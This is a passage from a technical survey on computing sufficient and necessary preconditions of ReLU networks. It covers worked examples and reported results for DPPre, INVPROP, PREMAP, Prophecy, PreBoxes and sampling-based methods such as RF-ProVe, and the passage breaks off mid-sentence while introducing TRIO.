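An exact backward analysis adds a case whenever a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. Approximate methods replace the network with linear functions, whose preimages can be computed in one step, and split the input region only where the replacement is too inaccurate. The resulting sufficient precondition often has far fewer polyhedra than the exact one, but it leaves out some inputs that satisfy the output property.

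### One polyhedron from one linear bound

The margin of a property is a number that is at least 0 exactly when the property holds. For class 1 in the small network, the margin is y1 − y2 = h1 + h2 − 1. Suppose a linear function g never exceeds the margin in a box of inputs. Wherever g(x) ≥ 0 in the box, the margin is also at least 0, so the property holds. These inputs form a polyhedron that is a sufficient precondition.

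Backsubstitution, the calculation behind DeepPoly, produces such a function. DeepPoly goes on to turn the function into a number by inserting the limits of the input region. A precondition method stops one step earlier and keeps the formula. In the small network, max(z, 0) is always at least z, so

h1 + h2 − 1 ≥ z1 + z2 − 1 = 2·x1 − 1.

The right-hand side is at least 0 where x1 ≥ 1/2. This region has an area of 1 inside the input square, while the exact preimage has an area of 1.25. One polyhedron therefore covers 80% of the exact preimage, which takes three polyhedra to describe in full. Miné's single-polyhedron analysis missed this half-plane and found only 30%.

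The result depends on the choice of lower bound. For an unstable ReLU, every lower bound h ≥ a·z with a slope a between 0 and 1 is valid. With slope 1 for the first ReLU and slope 0 for the second, the polyhedron becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 1, which covers only 40% of the preimage. With slope 0 for both, the condition becomes −1 ≥ 0, so the polyhedron is empty. Recent methods therefore search for good slopes.

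If the property has several inequalities, each gets its own linear bound, and the polyhedron is the set of inputs where every bound is at least 0. Linear upper bounds on the margins give a necessary precondition in the same way.

Linear bounds can give a poor result even when the exact preimage is simple. For class 2, counting ties, the margin is 1 − h1 − h2. The ReLUs now have negative signs, so a lower bound on the margin requires upper bounds on the ReLUs. On the full input square, z1 and z2 range from −2 to 2, and the straight-line upper bound is h ≤ 0.5·z + 1. Substituting this bound for both ReLUs gives a margin of at least −1 − x1, which is non-negative only on the edge x1 = −1. The resulting polyhedron has no area, although the exact preimage is a single polyhedron that covers more than two thirds of the square.

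### Splitting where the bound is loose

Splitting a region on the sign of a ReLU's input removes that ReLU's error. For class 1 in the small network, two splits are enough:

| Splits | Pieces | Area | Share of the exact preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x1 ≥ 1/2 | 1 | 80% |
| on z2 | x1 ≥ 1/2 with z2 ≥ 0; x1 + x2 ≥ 1 with z2 ≤ 0 | 1.125 | 90% |
| on z2, then on z1 where z2 ≥ 0 | the three exact pieces | 1.25 | 100% |

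The half with z2 ≤ 0 needs no further split. The second ReLU outputs 0 there, so class 1 requires h1 ≥ 1, which is equivalent to z1 ≥ 1. The bound h1 ≥ z1 gives exactly this condition. In the other half, the class-1 inputs with negative z1 form a triangle. The piece x1 ≥ 1/2 covers half of the triangle's area, and the last split recovers the rest.

An analyser can also split on an input. Halving the square at x2 = 0 gains nothing, since the best polyhedra in the two halves together still cover 80% of the preimage. Halving both parts again, at x2 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5, raises the coverage to 100% with four pieces. A rule that scores cuts only by their immediate gain in area would give the first cut a score of zero.

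For class 2, splitting on z2 raises the covered share of the exact preimage from 0% to about 48%. Then splitting both halves on z1 raises it to 100%, but with four pieces for a set that one polyhedron could describe. Selective splitting therefore doesn't guarantee the fewest polyhedra. Its advantage is that the analyser can stop after any split and still have a valid precondition.

### DPPre and the fixed grid

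*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an early method of this kind, DPPre. DPPre divides the input region into a grid with k parts in each direction and runs DeepPoly on each cell to get linear bounds on every output in terms of the inputs. In each cell, it keeps the inputs for which the lists of lower and upper bounds both lie in the acceptable output set. The precondition is the union of these inputs over all cells.

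Sotoudeh and Thakur state this test for any convex output set. It is sound when the set is a box, but not when the set is a comparison between outputs, such as y1 ≥ y2. For example, when the test is applied to the whole square of the small network, the linear bounds at the input (0.3, 0) put y1 between 0.3 and 1.15 and y2 between −0.15 and 0.7. The lower bounds satisfy y1 ≥ y2 (0.3 ≥ −0.15), and so do the upper bounds (1.15 ≥ 0.7). But the actual outputs are y1 = 0.3 and y2 = 0.7, so the predicted class is 2. Bounding the margin y1 − y2 directly avoids this error.

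The grid is also inefficient. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested DPPre on an ACAS Xu network, varying only the two coordinates of the other aircraft's position. With k = 25, it took 8 to 10 seconds for each of eight scenarios. With k = 100 (10,000 cells), it took 128 to 153 seconds, and the results were still imprecise. Enumerating the linear regions exactly took 10 to 13 seconds for the same scenarios, although each had 30,000 to 40,000 regions. If all five inputs varied, a grid with k = 100 would have ten billion cells.

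DPPre accepts one convex output set at a time. For a property with an "or", the analyser has to run it once for each disjunct and combine the results.

### INVPROP and half-spaces around the preimage

A necessary precondition is useful when the output set describes something to avoid, such as a collision. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, an algorithm that builds a necessary precondition from half-spaces. For each of several directions c, it looks for a number b such that c·x ≥ b for every input x in the preimage. The intersection of these half-spaces is a polyhedron that contains the whole preimage.

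To find b, INVPROP uses the output property as well as the input region. Write the property as r(x) ≤ 0, which for class 1 means r = 1 − h1 − h2. For any number γ ≥ 0 and any input in the preimage, γ·r(x) is at most 0, so

c·x ≥ c·x + γ·r(x).

Any lower bound on the right-hand side over the input box is therefore also a lower bound on c·x over the preimage. Backsubstitution can compute such a bound, and gradient ascent adjusts γ and the ReLU slopes to maximize it. INVPROP needs no linear-programming solver for this, so it runs efficiently on graphics processors.

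The left half of the small network's input square, where x1 lies between −1 and 0, shows the calculation. The goal is a lower bound on x1 for class-1 inputs:

1. In this half, z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 1, so each h is at most (z + 2)/3.
2. Substituting these bounds shows that x1 + γ·r(x) is at least x1 + γ·(1 − (2·x1 + 4)/3).
3. With γ = 1.5, the terms in x1 cancel, and the result is −1/2. Every class-1 input in this half therefore has x1 ≥ −1/2.
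4. With x1 now between −1/2 and 0, both weighted sums are at least −1.5. Repeating the calculation with these tighter ranges gives x1 ≥ −1/4.

Each further round halves the distance to the true limit, which is 0. Without the initial split at x1 = 0, the same calculation would give only x1 ≥ −1, which excludes nothing.

Repeated tightening matters even more in deeper networks, because the output property can tighten the ranges of neurons in every earlier layer. In one of the tests by Kotha and colleagues, repeated tightening shrank the volume of the result by a factor of about 10,000. But if INVPROP refines every layer, the running time grows with the square of the network's depth.

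A single polyhedron that contains the preimage can't be smaller than the preimage's convex hull. For class 1, the hull is the right half of the square, which has 1.6 times the area of the preimage. INVPROP gets a tighter fit by splitting the input region and taking the union of one polyhedron for each part. Kotha and colleagues tested this on a classifier with two inputs, two ordinary classes and an additional output for unfamiliar data. The preimage was the set of inputs where either ordinary class scores higher than the additional output. Without splitting, INVPROP took under four seconds to find a polyhedron with 4.39 times the volume of the preimage. An exact solver for the same half-spaces reduced the ratio to 1.47 but took 26 minutes. With the input region divided into quarters, INVPROP reached 1.14 in 12 seconds.

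The property in this test contains an "or", since either ordinary class may win. INVPROP accepts only linear inequalities joined by "and", so Kotha and colleagues add a unit that computes the larger of the two scores, a and b, as max(a − b, 0) + b. To pass b through the added ReLU layer unchanged, they subtract a known lower bound from it first and add the bound back afterwards. This keeps that ReLU active, so it introduces no error.

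The number of half-spaces is another limitation. In two dimensions, Kotha and colleagues used half-spaces in 40 evenly spaced directions. With many inputs, the practical choice is a box, which needs two half-spaces for each input and may be much larger than the preimage.

### PREMAP and splitting by volume

PREMAP computes both sufficient and necessary preconditions. In the 2025 journal version, Zhang and colleagues describe the following loop for a sufficient one:

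1. Compute a linear lower bound for each inequality of the output property over the whole input box. Together with the limits of the box, these bounds form the first polytope.
2. Estimate, from random samples, how much of the preimage each current polytope misses in its subregion.
3. Take the subregion with the largest missing volume and split it in two.
4. Compute a new polytope in each half, and repeat from step 2 until the union covers a target share of the preimage or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

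The samples only guide the search. Every polytope comes from a proved bound, so it contains no bad inputs even if the volume estimates are wrong. The coverage figures below are estimates because their denominator, the volume of the exact preimage, is estimated by sampling.

PREMAP chooses the ReLU slopes that make the polytope as large as possible, whereas an ordinary robustness verifier chooses those that give the best bound at the worst input in the region. Gradient methods can't maximize the number of samples inside the polytope, because a small change in slope usually leaves that number unchanged. PREMAP therefore maximizes a smooth score that also gives some weight to samples just outside the polytope.

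Users choose between splitting on inputs and splitting on ReLUs. For input splits, PREMAP tries halving the subregion along each input and keeps the split with the best smooth score. The smooth score helps when a split doesn't immediately increase the volume, as with the cut at x2 = 0, and when the first polytopes are empty. In three control tasks, it led to about 44% fewer polytopes on average than a rule based on volume alone.

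For ReLU splits, PREMAP picks the neuron that divides the samples most evenly. In later layers, the boundary where the neuron's pre-activation value z equals 0 can bend, so it can't form one side of a polytope. PREMAP therefore uses a linear lower bound on z to describe the half where z is positive, and a linear upper bound to describe the half where z is negative. The precondition may lose inputs between the two flat boundaries, but it still excludes every input that violates the required output property.

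A split also gives information about all the other neurons, because fewer inputs remain. PREMAP uses this information by adding a term to the bound. In the half where z ≤ 0, the product β·z is at most 0 for any β ≥ 0, so adding it to a lower bound leaves the bound valid. The search then adjusts β together with the slopes. On a digit classifier with ε = 0.09, this term raised the coverage of the preimage from 16.5% to 75.1% and reduced the number of polytopes from 733 to 563.

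The table shows sufficient preconditions. The control tasks use input splits, and the digit tasks use ReLU splits.

| Task | Network | Polytopes | Share of the exact preimage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parking lots (average) | 1 layer of 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| climb or descend advice (average) | 1 layer of 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| balancing a pole on a cart | 2 layers of 64 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
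| landing a spacecraft | 2 layers of 64 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| rejoining a flight formation | 2 layers of 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| digits, ε = 0.06 | 6 layers of 100 | 2 | 100% | 3 s |
| digits, ε = 0.07 | 6 layers of 100 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 s |
| digits, ε = 0.08 | 6 layers of 100 | 290 | 75.1% | 218 s |

For the parking network, exact preimages had 13 polytopes on average and took 53 minutes. For the climb-or-descend networks, they had 131 polytopes and took 106 minutes. The approximations need fewer polytopes and less time because they accept a gap of 5 to 10%. For larger networks, Zhang and colleagues set a target of 75%, and the number of polytopes still grew quickly with the input region. In the formation task, widening the range of one input from ±0.1 to ±0.3 raised the number of polytopes from 211 to 677, and moving the target closer to 100% had a similar effect.

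For digit images, a slightly larger patch can make the preimage much harder to cover. When every pixel in a 3 × 3 patch at the centre of an image could take any brightness, a single polytope covered the whole preimage. For a 4 × 4 patch, 678 polytopes covered only 43% of the preimage. Patches in a corner could be larger, perhaps because central pixels affect more ReLUs.

Input splits work better when there are few inputs, since one cut can fix the status of many ReLUs. For a small region of the pole-balancing task, input splits needed 3 polytopes, while ReLU splits needed 106. But with 784 pixels, trying every input for each cut takes too much memory and time, so the digit tasks use ReLU splits.

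On the parking network, INVPROP found slightly tighter necessary preconditions than PREMAP, in less time. Zhang and colleagues also tested a later version of INVPROP that can compute sufficient preconditions. On the formation task, it covered 44% of the preimage with 295 polytopes in six minutes, whereas PREMAP covered 76.5% with 20 polytopes in 13 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how PREMAP chooses splits, and they suggest combining the two methods.

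PREMAP's output set must be a single polyhedron. For a property with an "or", the analyser can either run PREMAP once for each disjunct or add a maximum unit, as Kotha and colleagues do. The union of the separate runs' results is still a sufficient precondition, but pieces from different runs may overlap, so adding their volumes can overcount. With a maximum unit, a single linear bound captures at most one side of the "or". For example, the margin of |y| ≥ t, with t positive, is |y| − t. Writing |y| as y + 2·max(−y, 0) and bounding the ReLU with slope a gives the lower bound (1 − 2a)·y − t. Requiring this bound to be at least 0 gives y ≥ t when a = 0, y ≤ −t when a = 1, and no solutions when a = 1/2. The analyser needs to split on the added ReLU to get both ranges.

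If ten outputs each have two acceptable ranges, up to 1,024 separate regions may still need their own polytopes. An approximate method can stop once the largest polytopes together cover the target volume, but this helps only if a few regions contain most of the volume.

### A faster version for image classifiers

Björklund and colleagues kept PREMAP's loop and its restriction to polyhedral output sets, but changed how it tightens bounds, draws samples and chooses which ReLUs to split. Their version focuses on sufficient preconditions and ReLU splits.

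After each split, the new version of PREMAP also tightens the ranges of earlier layers and of the inputs. For example, suppose x2 lies between 0.5 and 1 in the small network. In the half where z2 ≥ 0, x1 must be at least 0.5 because z2 = x1 − x2, so the lower limit of x1 rises from −1 to 0.5. INVPROP also carries information backwards like this, but the new version of PREMAP does it in one quick pass instead of a long optimisation.

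Each split divides the samples between the two halves, so samples become scarce as regions shrink. The new version draws more with a method called hit-and-run, which starts at a point inside the region, picks a random direction, and moves to a random position on the line through the region in that direction. If all the samples fall on one side of a split, the analyser can safely skip the other side.

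The old rule chose a ReLU that divided the samples evenly, which is a weak indicator of whether the bounds will improve. The new rule estimates how much error a split would remove. Where z is negative, the bound h ≥ z is too low by |z|. The rule combines the largest error, the area between the bound and the true function, and the average error over the samples, weighting each by how strongly the neuron affects the output. In a comparison of 12 candidate rules, dividing the samples evenly was among the worst.

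Björklund and colleagues ran both versions on the control tasks with ReLU splits and a limit of ten minutes:

| Task | Pieces, old | Pieces, new | Share of the preimage, old | Share of the preimage, new | Time, old | Time, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parking lots | 3 | 2 | 91.6% | 91.8% | 0.39 s | 0.05 s |
| climb or descend advice | 21 | 17 | 90.5% | 93.1% | 5.6 s | 0.16 s |
| landing a spacecraft | 2,746 | 814 | 57.4% | 75.0% | 600 s | 37 s |
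| balancing a pole | 1,602 | 1,851 | 42.4% | 75.0% | 600 s | 118 s |
| rejoining a formation | 1,159 | 4,743 | 0.0% | 20.7% | 600 s | 596 s |

The new version is clearly faster, but neither version used input splits here, which are better suited to controllers with few inputs. The figures therefore compare the two versions fairly, but they are not the best available results for these tasks.

The main gains are on images. Björklund and colleagues placed patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels on photographs of traffic signs and let every colour value in the patch vary, which gives 27 to 108 free inputs. The target was to cover 90% of the preimage within ten minutes. For a network with three layers of 300 ReLUs, the new version reached the target in 408 of 500 cases, compared with 351 for the old one. For a convolutional network whose first layer alone has 28,800 ReLUs, the new version reached it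 in 358 cases and the old one in 244.

Some of these cases need no splitting because the first polytope already reaches the target. Of the other 342 cases for the convolutional network, the new version completed 185 and the old one 54. The new version therefore left almost half of the cases that need splitting unfinished after ten minutes, even though the patch covers a small part of the image.

### Why a yes-or-no answer is easier

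Robustness verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use the same linear bounds and splits in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole region. It stops if the bound proves the property or if it finds a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part.

Take the square where x1 and x2 lie between −0.4 and 0.4 in the small network, and the property that h1 + h2 stays below 1:

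1. On the whole square, backsubstitution gives an upper bound of 1.2, which decides nothing.
2. The verifier splits on z2. Where z2 ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is at most 0.8, so the verifier discards this part.
3. Where z2 ≥ 0, the bound is still 1.2, so the verifier splits this part on z1.
4. Both new parts have a bound of 0.8. The verifier discards them too and reports that the property holds.

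The splits are the same as in the class-1 precondition, and both calculations end with three cases. But the verifier discards each case after settling it, while a precondition has to keep a polyhedron for every case with good inputs. Anyone using the precondition also has to check inputs against the whole list.

The larger difference appears when a region contains both good and bad inputs. A verifier can stop at the first bad input, but a precondition has to follow the whole boundary between the two classes. In Zhang and colleagues' pole-balancing example, α,β-CROWN took seven seconds to report that the property fails somewhere in a region, while PREMAP took under four seconds to find two polytopes that cover 94.9% of the inputs where the property holds.

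An approximate precondition can sometimes be easier to compute than a robustness verdict, because it may leave out the hardest inputs. For one digit with ε = 0.04, α,β-CROWN reached no conclusion after 267 seconds. In three seconds, PREMAP produced two polytopes that contained every sampled input in the region. This doesn't prove robustness, since the samples could have missed a gap between the polytopes, and a verifier has to check even the smallest gaps.

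Verifiers can also use precondition methods to prove robustness. A verifier can assume that the network gives a wrong answer and use INVPROP to tighten every neuron's range under that assumption. If the ranges contradict each other, the assumption is false. Kotha and colleagues added this method to α,β-CROWN and tested it on four networks that classify digits, with 50 images each. The number of images proved robust rose from 149 to 154.

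They also used an object-detection benchmark from the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. The network has 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 348 of the 464 properties within four seconds each, without refining the ranges of any hidden layer. Of the remaining 116, it proved 48 within five minutes, and INVPROP added six more. Most of these proofs therefore succeeded because the bounds were tight enough from the start, without the verifier splitting the problem into many cases. Computing a precondition for a region that contains many bad inputs still requires splitting.

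### Controllers and repeated time steps

A neural controller takes the state of a system, such as an aircraft's position and speed, outputs an action, and then repeats this with the new state. Engineers want to know which states lead to a collision or a goal after several steps. A backward analysis can find these states by using the precondition for one step as the output property for the step before it.

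The number of polyhedra can then grow with time as well as with the size of the network. If each polyhedron were replaced by three new ones at every step, a single polyhedron would become 59,049 after ten steps. Errors can also accumulate, because each step starts from the approximate result of the last one.

Kotha and colleagues avoid the accumulation by joining copies of the controller and the system's equations into one deep network. For a simple system with two state variables, ten steps become a network of 21 layers. They applied INVPROP to the whole network and in 18 seconds found a polyhedron with 1.46 times the volume of the exact preimage. An earlier method took 43 seconds, and its result was about 4,000 times larger than the preimage. For a drone model with six state variables, INVPROP's box around the states that lead to a collision had a volume of 0.000025, compared with 0.064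 for the earlier method with 15,625 partitions.

These systems have linear equations of motion. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) treats non-linear systems with random disturbances. As in Miné's loop with random additions, the sufficient and necessary preconditions differ even without approximation. Suppose the next state is half the current state x plus a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is the range from −1 to 1. The system always ends in the target if |x| is at most 1.8, and it can end there if |x| is at most 2.2. To guarantee that a system reaches a goal, an analysis needs the first set and may under-approximate it. To guarantee that a system avoids a danger, it needs the second set and may over-approximate it.

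To bound the states that may reach the target, Akinwande and colleagues enclose the equations of motion between piecewise-linear bounds and combine them with the network in a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables, such as whether a ReLU is active, can only be 0 or 1. Solving it for the smallest and largest value of each state variable gives a box. The analyser then repeats the calculation with this box as the new domain, because a smaller domain allows tighter bounds, and stops when the box no longer shrinks noticeably.

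The analysis searches inside the first box for a smaller box of states that must reach the target. One version shrinks the box towards its centre. Another tests sample states and fits the largest box inside the convex hull of those that reach the target. A third looks for the largest box that contains no sample that misses the target, which suits irregular sets but takes more computation. In every version, the analyser accepts the box only after a forward analysis confirms that the whole box leads into the target.

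Each time step therefore produces one box rather than a growing union, but the box is less precise. If the good states form two separate regions, a single inner box can contain only part of one of them.

For several steps, the analyser can repeat the one-step calculation or encode all the steps in one larger optimisation problem, which is more precise but harder to solve. Akinwande and colleagues also combine backward and forward analysis. For an avoidance property, the forward analysis starts from the initial states and the backward analysis starts from the dangerous ones. The system is safe if the forward sets contain no dangerous state and the last forward set doesn't overlap any of the backward sets.

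The tests covered a cart, a car and a rotating aircraft with six state variables. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools for both kinds of set. They still run at least three quarters of the time steps forwards, because each backward step generally takes more computation. For the car, 47 of the 50 steps are forward.

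## Can a precondition be guessed first and checked afterwards?

A tool can find a precondition without backward analysis by guessing a region from examples and then using a forward verifier to check whether every input in it satisfies the output property. If the verifier proves this, the region is a sufficient precondition, however crude the guess was.

Suppose a tool samples inputs to the small network, and every sample with x1 above 0.5 gets class 1. The tool could then propose the box where x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −1 and 1. The linear bound h1 + h2 ≥ 2·x1, which PREMAP-style methods use to derive the same region, also proves this guess without propagating polyhedra backwards through the network.

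### Activation patterns from data

Prophecy, which Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) present in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, guesses activation patterns. A pattern may leave some ReLUs unspecified, and it is a precondition if every input that follows it satisfies the output property. Starting from one input with an acceptable output, Prophecy works as follows:

1. Record the status of every ReLU for this input.
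2. Ask the verifier Reluplex whether the pattern alone guarantees the output property. If it doesn't, add the property itself as a further condition and stop.
3. Otherwise, drop the conditions on whole layers, starting with the last, until the guarantee fails. Restore the layer that made it fail.
4. Drop the conditions in that layer one at a time, and keep every removal that preserves the guarantee.

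In the small network, both ReLUs are inactive for the input (−0.5, 0). Every input with this pattern gets class 2, since both ReLUs output 0. Neither inactivity condition can be dropped, because the inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) each have one active ReLU and get class 1. The resulting precondition, x1 ≤ −|x2|, covers 36% of the class-2 inputs. For the class-1 input (0.8, 0.1), the pattern alone doesn't guarantee class 1, because (0.2, 0.1) has the same pattern and gets class 2. Step 2 therefore adds the condition h1 + h2 ≥ 1, which gives the quadrilateral from the exact backward analysis.

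Each result is a single polyhedron, because the pattern specifies every ReLU that feeds into the ones it keeps. Many of these polyhedra are tiny. On a digit classifier with ten layers of ten ReLUs, one pattern specified all 100 ReLUs and matched only one of the 60,000 training images, while the best pattern matched 3,904.

Patterns that specify ReLUs in only one layer match more inputs, since each pattern represents a union of polyhedra in the input space. To find these patterns, Prophecy records the ReLUs' status for many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the output from that status. Each path through the tree is a candidate precondition. One candidate for the digit 6 specified six ReLUs in the seventh layer and matched 5,145 images.

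A candidate may need strengthening before the proof succeeds. For an ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues found a fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" that matched about 109,000 of 384,221 sampled inputs. When they used it in a larger proof, they had to specify 48 of the layer's 50 ReLUs, so the 109,000 figure applies only to the original guess. They also extracted 3,600 single polyhedra from the matching inputs and proved them all, in about a minute each. Other patterns with many matching inputs remained unproved after 12 hours.

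The current version of the tool, described in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), also accepts thresholds on neuron values and uses a different verifier, Marabou. It encloses the matching training inputs in one box and their values in the chosen layer in another, then tries to prove the property within both boxes. A proof therefore doesn't cover inputs that follow the rule but lie outside the boxes. If the proof fails, the tool narrows the layer values, and then the inputs, to those of a single example.

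Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule sets thresholds on the ten output scores, and these thresholds already keep eight of the nine rival scores below the score for 5. A rule for the digit 2, based on the previous layer, was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine rivals and timed out on the other three.

Without a proof, a rule can be much less reliable than it looks. Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict when it classifies an image correctly. They tested these rules on other images but didn't prove them. One rule for correct classification was right for every training image it matched, but for only 67% of the test images it matched.

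### How PreBoxes guesses and checks

PreBoxes, the tool by Liu and colleagues, looks for boxes in the input space. It first extends the network so that a single output is positive when the property holds, and then takes these steps:

1. Divide the input region into a grid of small boxes, or cells.
2. Evaluate the network at points spaced evenly along the edges of each cell. Discard the cell if any point violates the property.
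3. Merge neighbouring cells that remain into larger boxes, which may overlap or contain one another.
4. Send the boxes to the verifier α,β-CROWN, starting with those made of the most cells. If a box passes, skip every smaller box inside it.
5. Sample the boxes that failed or timed out. If a large enough share of the samples is good, divide the box again and repeat the process.

In step 5, PreBoxes divides a box evenly if the verifier timed out. If the verifier found a counterexample, the tool cuts out a small box around it, on the assumption that other violations lie nearby.

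For class 1 in the small network, a four-by-four grid has cells of width 0.5. The four cells with x1 ≥ 1/2 remain after step 2 and merge into one box, so the verifier runs once instead of four times. Half of each of two other cells is also good, but step 2 discards both cells because sampling finds bad points in them. PreBoxes never returns to discarded cells, so it covers only 80% of the exact preimage. An eight-by-eight grid would raise the coverage to 90%.

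### Why the samples prove nothing

One bad sample is enough to rule a cell out of a precondition, but a cell whose samples are all good may still contain bad inputs. In the earlier example, the property requires y1 and y2 each to be at least 0.25 away from 0.5. The four corners of the input square and the midpoints of its edges all satisfy this property. If PreBoxes sampled only these eight points, it would propose the entire square as the precondition. But two strips of bad inputs cross the square, and at (0.5, 0) both outputs are 0.5.

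More samples make such mistakes rarer but can't exclude them, since bad inputs may lie entirely inside a cell. The guarantee comes from step 4 alone and applies to the original network for every input in an accepted box. It is as reliable as the verifier, including its handling of rounding errors. A bad guess wastes a verifier call or loses coverage but can't make the result unsound.

### Coverage and running time of PreBoxes

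Liu and colleagues tested PreBoxes on over 20 networks with 23 properties from four benchmarks: a synthetic classifier, a controller that balances a pole on a cart, ACAS Xu, and networks that estimate the size of database query results. They compared it with an early version of PREMAP. The table shows the share of the exact preimage that each method covered, estimated from samples.

| Task | PreBoxes | Early PREMAP |
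|---|---|---|
| pole balancing, large region, push left | 80.5% in 21 s | 0% after 36 min |
| pole balancing, large region, push right | 78.2% in 16 s | 0% after 45 min |
| pole balancing, small region, push left | 60.2% in 81 s | 75.2% in 81 s |
| pole balancing, small region, push right | 33.5% in 20 s | 75.4% in 20 s |
| ACAS Xu, eight tests of 10 min | 5% to 34% | 50% to 63% in three tests, 0% in five |

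Linear bounds are loose on a large region, so PREMAP's first polytopes can be empty. PreBoxes divides the region before it computes any bounds, which helps when the region is large. On the small region, which has about 1/400,000 of the large region's volume, the bounds are tight and PREMAP's slanted polytopes cover more than PreBoxes does.

PreBoxes also accepts properties that contain an "or", which the early PREMAP does not. To test these, Liu and colleagues let all five ACAS Xu inputs vary over their full ranges and allowed an hour for each test. Coverage ranged from 0.8% to 46.9%. The two lowest results, 0.8% and 1.3%, were for the property that "clear of conflict" is not selected. Liu and colleagues still consider these preconditions substantial because of the average width of their boxes. But that average combines distances of up to 60,760 feet with angles that span only about 6.3 radians,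 so a box can have a large average width even if it is very narrow in both angles.

The database networks combine ReLUs with sigmoids, which an exact polyhedral analysis can't handle. For one of them, PreBoxes covered 99.9% of the preimage in 9 seconds with four free inputs, 98.9% in 36 seconds with five, and 93.1% in 183 seconds with six. The grid divided each input into five intervals, so each additional input multiplied the number of cells by five, and the running time grew at a similar rate.

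### Boxes with a stated confidence

Some methods replace the proof with a statistical test. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, which samples points from a region. It accepts the region if every sample is good, discards it if every sample is bad, and otherwise divides it and repeats the test on each part. This can produce thousands of small boxes.

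RF-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues presented in 2025, aims for fewer boxes. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them, then trains many shallow decision trees to separate the good inputs from the bad. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box. RF-ProVe takes the leaves that contain only good training points, draws new samples in each, and rejects a box if any of its new samples is bad. It adds boxes from one tree after another until their estimated coverage reaches the target.

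The number of new samples follows from a short calculation. If the good share of a box is below R, the chance that n independent samples are all good is less than Rⁿ. To keep this chance below δ, the test needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

Marzari and colleagues chose R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which requires 1,379 samples. With 99.9% confidence, bad inputs make up at most 0.5% of the volume of a box that passes.

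This confidence applies to the share of bad inputs in the box, not to any individual input. A box with 0.1% bad inputs is within the stated tolerance and passes the test about a quarter of the time. An attacker who searches for the bad inputs may find them, so passing the test does not establish local robustness. It supports only a quantitative claim, such as "at least 99.5% of this box is class 1".

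The claim also applies only to each box separately, so when RF-ProVe tests many boxes, the chance that at least one substandard box passes can be well above 0.1%. A joint guarantee for 1,024 boxes would require replacing δ with δ/1,024, which only doubles the samples per box to 2,761.

Two other details weaken the guarantee. RF-ProVe accepts a leaf without new samples if it already contains enough good training points, but these points are not an independent test because the tree selected the leaf for having them. The accepted boxes may also overlap, and if their good parts overlap more than their bad parts, the share of bad inputs in the union can exceed 0.5% even when every box meets the limit.

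In the experiments, the measured errors were nevertheless below the limit. The table gives the number of pieces, the coverage of the exact preimage, and the time:

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe | Bad share, RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| climb or descend advice | 15; 90.8%; 13 s | 122; 90.5%; 0.7 s | 15; 90.5%; 0.3 s | 0.06% |
| balancing a pole | 66; 75.5%; 32 s | 72; 76.5%; 2 s | 22; 76.8%; 4.5 s | 0.3% |
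| landing a spacecraft | 97; 75.1%; 85 s | 440; 76.5%; 12 s | 42; 75.6%; 59 s | 0.3% |
| rejoining a formation | 1,002; 78.7%; 656 s | 4,929; 85.0%; 260 s | 136; 90.1%; 66 s | 0.3% |

PREMAP takes longer to run but gives a stronger guarantee, because its pieces contain no bad inputs. On the last task, ε-ProVe ran out of memory before it reached the 90% target. The new samples in RF-ProVe also matter, because without them 3.4% of the volume was bad in the formation task and 3.5% in the landing task.

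Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on coverage, but with trees of depth 5, as in the experiments, and four inputs, the theorem needs about 1.4 billion training points. The experiments used 20,000, so the coverage figures in the table rest on sampling rather than on the theorem. In a synthetic test with up to 30 inputs and a looser error limit of 5%, coverage stayed above 75%.

### Enumerating unsafe regions during training

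Boxes that may contain errors can guide training if a proof follows. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* uses decision trees like those of RF-ProVe to train a network V that certifies a set of safe states, defined as all states x with V(x) ≤ 0. Each state in the set must satisfy the safety constraint, and the system's next state from there must also be in the set.

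During training, the trees produce boxes that cover most of the states violating either condition. The training program samples states from the boxes, checks each one, and adjusts V using the violations. The boxes may include states that violate neither condition, since the check removes them, but they should not miss whole regions of violations. Once the program finds no new violations, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming tries to prove that both conditions hold everywhere. If it finds a counterexample, training resumes.

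The usual alternative to enumeration searches for individual violations by following gradients. On a robot arm with six state variables, the enumeration method certified 70% of the truly safe states in 29 minutes on average, compared with 49% in 133 minutes for the gradient method. The gradient method's running time varied greatly between its three runs. On a model racing car, the enumeration method certified 62% of the safe states in 29 minutes, while the gradient method produced no certificate within 150 minutes.

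The proof applies to the final, adjusted V. It assumes that a fixed backup controller steers the system and that a ReLU network describes the resulting motion. The guarantee extends to the physical system only if this model is exact throughout the certified set. In simulations with a steering delay and randomly placed obstacles, the car crashed in four of five runs under the backup controller alone. It never crashed under the complete safety filter, which switches to the backup controller only when necessary, but the filter also used an emergency braking rule that the proof doesn't cover.

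### Learning a model whose preimages are simple

Another approach is to choose a model whose preimages are easy to write down. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, propose TRIO, which predicts a single number with the formula

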